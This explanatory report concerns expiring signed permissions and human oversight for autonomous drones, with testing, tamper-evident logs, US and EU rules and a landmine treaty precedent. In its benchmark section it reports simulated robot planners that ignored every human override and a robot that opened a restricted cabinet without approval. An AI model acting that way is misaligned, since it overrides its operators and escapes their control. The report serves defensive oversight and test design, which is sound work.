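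The false-lapse test matters because a drone that never worked at all would pass most of the other tests. A lapse during a six-minute outage means that the software or the renewal process is faulty. Too many lapses during long outages mean that the software works but ten minutes is a poor choice for this terrain. With 70 outages a day averaging 4 minutes, the earlier formula predicts about seven lapses a day, so a ceiling of eight is reasonable.

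Testers can try every order of a short list of messages. Permission 31, renewal 32, withdrawal 33 and new permission 34 can arrive in 24 orders, and drone 4 should hold permission 34 at the end of each. Running each order four times, with the drone restarted after a different message each time, makes 96 runs, which a test bench can complete overnight.

The test with a stolen key will probably show a much longer exposure window, because a thief near drone 4 could keep renewing its permission until the drone received the new list of issuers or the certificate for the station's key expired. If that certificate lasts a day, the thief could keep renewing the permission for up to a day. The fire service should record this as a separate limit and use short-lived certificates.

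### Plotting what the drone may do against what the operator wants

A pass or fail result may not show when a permission changed. In his August commentary for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli recommends plotting a weapon's permissions over time during a simulated attack. Testers can then see whether permissions shrink at the declared point, return too early or switch back and forth under pulsed interference. He notes that US test policy doesn't yet explicitly require testers to record permissions over time.

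The plot is more useful with a second line showing what the operator wants. Let *H*(*t*) be the set of actions the enforcement point would allow at time *t*, and *I*(*t*) the set the operator wants it to allow. Actions in *H* but not in *I* are excess permission, and actions in *I* but not in *H* are needless restriction. In a bench test, testers can find *H* by sending the enforcement point the same list of trial requests every second. They get *I* from the operator, who has to press a button when making each decision, even if the link is down.

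Suppose drone 4 may photograph the ridge under a ten-minute permission and may cross the helicopter approach path only with a live link. At minute 5 it receives a renewal, and then the link drops. At minute 9 the operator calls in a helicopter and wants the drone out of both places. The helicopter leaves at minute 20, and the link returns just before minute 22.

| Minutes | Ridge: wanted | Ridge: allowed | Approach path: wanted | Approach path: allowed |
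|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 to 9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9 to 15 | no | yes | no | no |
| 15 to 20 | no | no | no | no |
| 20 to 22 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 22 to 24 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| After 24 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On paper, each action would have its own strip, with one line for "wanted" and another for "allowed". In the ridge strip, the "wanted" line falls at minute 9 and the "allowed" line at minute 15, leaving six minutes of excess, which is within the limit. The operator wants the ridge again at minute 20, and the "allowed" line rises two minutes later. The approach path has no excess, but it has seven minutes of needless restriction caused by requiring a live link and three good tests.

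If the "allowed" line for the ridge rose again at minute 17, the drone would have failed the test, perhaps because a relay had delivered an old renewal. A report that gave only the total time without permission might not show this. Testers also shouldn't subtract the time the drone was needlessly restricted from its time without permission, because a few lost photographs don't make up for a drone in the helicopter's way. They can ignore differences of less than two seconds between the two records, since the clocks behind them may differ by that much.

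### What EmbodiedGovBench tests

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a similar way to judge robots, in which finishing the task isn't enough to pass. The benchmark, published in April, covers seven areas:

- using only permitted abilities
- coping with worsening conditions
- recovering from failures
- keeping rules valid in a new setting
- staying within the rules after a software upgrade
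- responding to a human override
- keeping complete records

Each test sets up a scene, disturbs it, records what happens and compares the record with rules fixed in advance. In one example, a kitchen robot opens a restricted cabinet to look for a mug. It finds the mug and completes the task, but fails the test because nobody approved opening the cabinet.

The paper's experiment ran four simulated planners through 125 household scenarios, 25 for each of five kinds of disturbance. It used neither of the two prototypes the paper describes, one for a single robot and one for a fleet.

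| How the planner works | Tasks completed | Overall governance score, out of 1 | Human overrides obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action most likely to be feasible | 89.6% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 89.6% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Writes its own control code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 40% |
| Checks the rules before acting | 69.6% | 0.94 | 100% |

The first three planners look almost equally good if only completed tasks are counted. The overall score can also mislead, because the first planner scored 0.72 while ignoring every override. A fire service should therefore require a pass on each test rather than accept a good average.

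The planner that checked the rules completed fewer tasks, and nearly half of the gap came from the override scenarios. Some of those overrides were orders to stop, so an unfinished task may have been the right result. About a fifth of all scenarios contained a conflict that no action could fully resolve, such as two rules that contradicted each other.

Some of the results need checking. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios didn't test recovery hard enough. They describe the code-writing planner as detecting 40 per cent of worsening conditions, but report 88 per cent in their results. They also wrote the rules that determined the right answers, and they haven't shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

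The experiment provides little evidence about poor links. The disturbances included slower responses and degraded sensors, but the researchers never disconnected a robot, let a permission expire or tested what happens when a withdrawal is lost in transit. They also did not run the fleet tests, which would cover delegation between robots. The format would suit tests of poor links well, and a fleet operator could add a lost link as another kind of disturbance.

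### Records made out of contact

Behind the ridge, drone 4 has to keep its own record. In Campbell's design, the platform logs every decision, check, alert and override, and links the entries with fingerprints. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*f*ₙ = H(*f*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Each log entry has a fingerprint, which is a hash of the entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one change too. This reveals tampering only if an earlier copy of a fingerprint exists somewhere the attacker can't reach. Otherwise, anyone who controls the whole log can change entry 40 and recompute the later fingerprints, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that looks complete.

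Drone 4 can guard against this by giving its latest fingerprint to every drone it meets. If drone 6 receives *f*₄₀ at 14:05, nobody can later change the first 40 entries without contradicting drone 6's copy. Entries after 14:05 have no such protection until drone 4 next meets another drone. A secure chip that signs each fingerprint and counts the entries would help protect these later entries, provided an attacker couldn't make the chip sign a false history.

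When contact returns, Campbell's platform has to upload its log, review any departures from its limits, check that nobody has altered its AI model, and renew its authority. Campbell estimates that the platform needs 1.8 megabytes of storage a day. If all of that were log entries, a day's record would take 25 minutes to send at 9,600 bits per second and almost 17 days at ten bits per second, so a sensor on the slower link could never catch up. It should send the latest 32-byte fingerprint, which takes about 26 seconds, and keep the full log for someone to collect.

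Reconciliation means comparing that log with everyone else's. For each photograph, the fire service should look for a permission that was in force, a signature from the ground station and an entry showing that drone 4 had received the permission. Clock errors complicate the comparison, but the chain preserves the order in which the drone wrote its entries. The drone should write one entry before an action and another after it, so that a crash in between leaves evidence that the action may have happened.

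Even a perfect chain doesn't prove that its entries are true. A faulty enforcement point can record a height of 80 metres while the drone is at 40. A missing entry is also ambiguous. If drone 4's log contains no withdrawal, the message may never have arrived, or the drone may have received it but not logged it. A signed acknowledgement in drone 6's log would show that drone 4 had received it, but without one, both explanations remain possible.

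The records are even weaker evidence of who authorised the flight. The signature on permission 31 shows only that somebody or something used key GS-2. The operator could sign each decision with a personal smart card, and the station could include that decision's number in the resulting renewals. An investigator could then connect a photograph to a card, but would still need the duty roster, and perhaps a witness, to connect the card to a person.

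### US rules on ending an engagement

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains a rule very close to an expiry time. The directive covers weapons that select targets by themselves, but not software agents used for cyber operations or unarmed platforms such as the wildfire fleet. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

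That phrase doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that the directive contains no such requirement, though officials and world leaders often cite one. For some autonomous weapons, the directive does require two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended environment can mean repeating both reviews.

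The rule about limits is more concrete. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, notes that the new text adds area and leaves room for other limits. He also notes that testing and training once had to "ensure" this behaviour and now must "provide sufficient confidence" in it, a softer requirement.

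A signed permission with an end time and a boundary is a natural way to carry out this rule. When the link is down, the weapon can't receive more input from the operator, so it has to end the engagement. But the directive doesn't require signatures or set a maximum time. In his June commentary for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli complains that the policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism for it.

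According to his August commentary, DoD Manual 5000.101 adds detail on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It calls for testing under electronic attack and with hostile inputs, and for testers to explore how a system behaves when it fails or only partly works. Tests with a lost link and a false clock would fit well here.

The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. It also says the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent attacks on its own troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

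In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. Anyone designing a system to meet the 2023 wording should first check whether it has been replaced.

### European and Singaporean rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act also requires these systems to record events automatically.

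The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover Campbell's sensors.

For civilian drones covered by the EU's aviation safety law, the Act leaves the detailed duties to aviation rules, which must take its requirements into account. Article 14 could apply more directly to the software agent in the fire service's office, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that decides which emergency crews to send first.

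An expiry time can help meet the duty to provide a way to stop the drone, because it works even when a stop command can't get through. The drone's fallback behaviour then determines whether it reaches a safe state.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework advising organisations to restrict what an AI agent can access and to decide which actions a person must approve. Time-limited permissions are one way to restrict access, but requests for approval still need a person who is available to answer them.

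### When a treaty requires weapons to expire

International law already requires some weapons to stop working after a set time. Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, requires at least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

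Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 could therefore remain after the first month, and the backup would have to disable at least 99 of them. The protocol describes this backup, self-deactivation, as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. The protocol is a useful precedent because it limits the failure rate and doesn't rely on a single timer. A remote sensor that controls a water valve could use a similar backup, with a spring that closes the valve when the battery runs out, even if the clock has failed.

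By the earlier formula, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one permission in 1,000 outlasts its limit. They could do this on a test bench for a ten-minute permission, but not for a month-long one unless they sped up the clock, which would leave the real clock untested.

The precedent is also limited, because most countries have since joined a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire. They evidently didn't think a reliable time limit made the weapon acceptable.

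Talks on autonomous weapons under the same UN convention have considered similar limits. In its 2023 report, the group of government experts said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. That wording sets no numerical limits. The group's mandate is to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons.

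### Whether an expiry time counts as human oversight

The abstract of Campbell's preprint claims that signed packages satisfy requirements for human oversight. This claim has some merit. In many systems, an action goes ahead unless a person objects in time. Oktenli argues in his June commentary that anything the machine finishes before that person can react was in practice done without authority. With a renewable permission, work instead stops unless somebody keeps approving it.

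Somebody has to be approving the permissions, but a signature can't show that anyone was. With seven drones and a renewal every minute, the ground station signs 420 permissions an hour, or one every 8.6 seconds. No operator can consider each one, so the station will renew them automatically, and it will keep producing valid signatures even if the operator falls asleep.

The fire service could let the station renew permissions automatically only while a recent human decision is in force. If the operator had to confirm each drone's task every 30 minutes, they would make 14 decisions an hour, about one every four minutes. An operator who fell asleep just after confirming drone 4's task would leave it working for up to 40 minutes, counting the last ten-minute permission. Shorter intervals would reduce that time, but they would also encourage the operator to press "confirm" without looking.

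The operator also needs recent information about what the drone has done. If drone 4 has been behind the ridge for 15 minutes and another drone is carrying its renewals, the operator is approving work without knowing what drone 4 has done in that time. Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Oktenli warns that a series of permitted steps can add up to serious harm. For example, each of drone 4's photographs may be within its limits, while together they track one family's movements along a road.

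The claim in the abstract also contradicts Campbell's list of questions that signatures can't settle. Elsewhere he says only that the packages support the oversight requirements, which is more accurate. An expiry time can enforce a decision to stop, or stop the work when nobody makes a decision, but it can't supply the judgment that the directive and Article 14 expect from a person.

The fire service should also test that judgment during exercises by planting situations in which the operator should refuse a renewal, such as a crewed aircraft on the map or a drone returning with the wrong pictures. It should record how many the operator catches and how long each decision takes. If the operator needs three minutes to notice the aircraft, drone 4 could remain active for 13 minutes and 23 seconds after the danger appeared, even though the permission system had passed its test.
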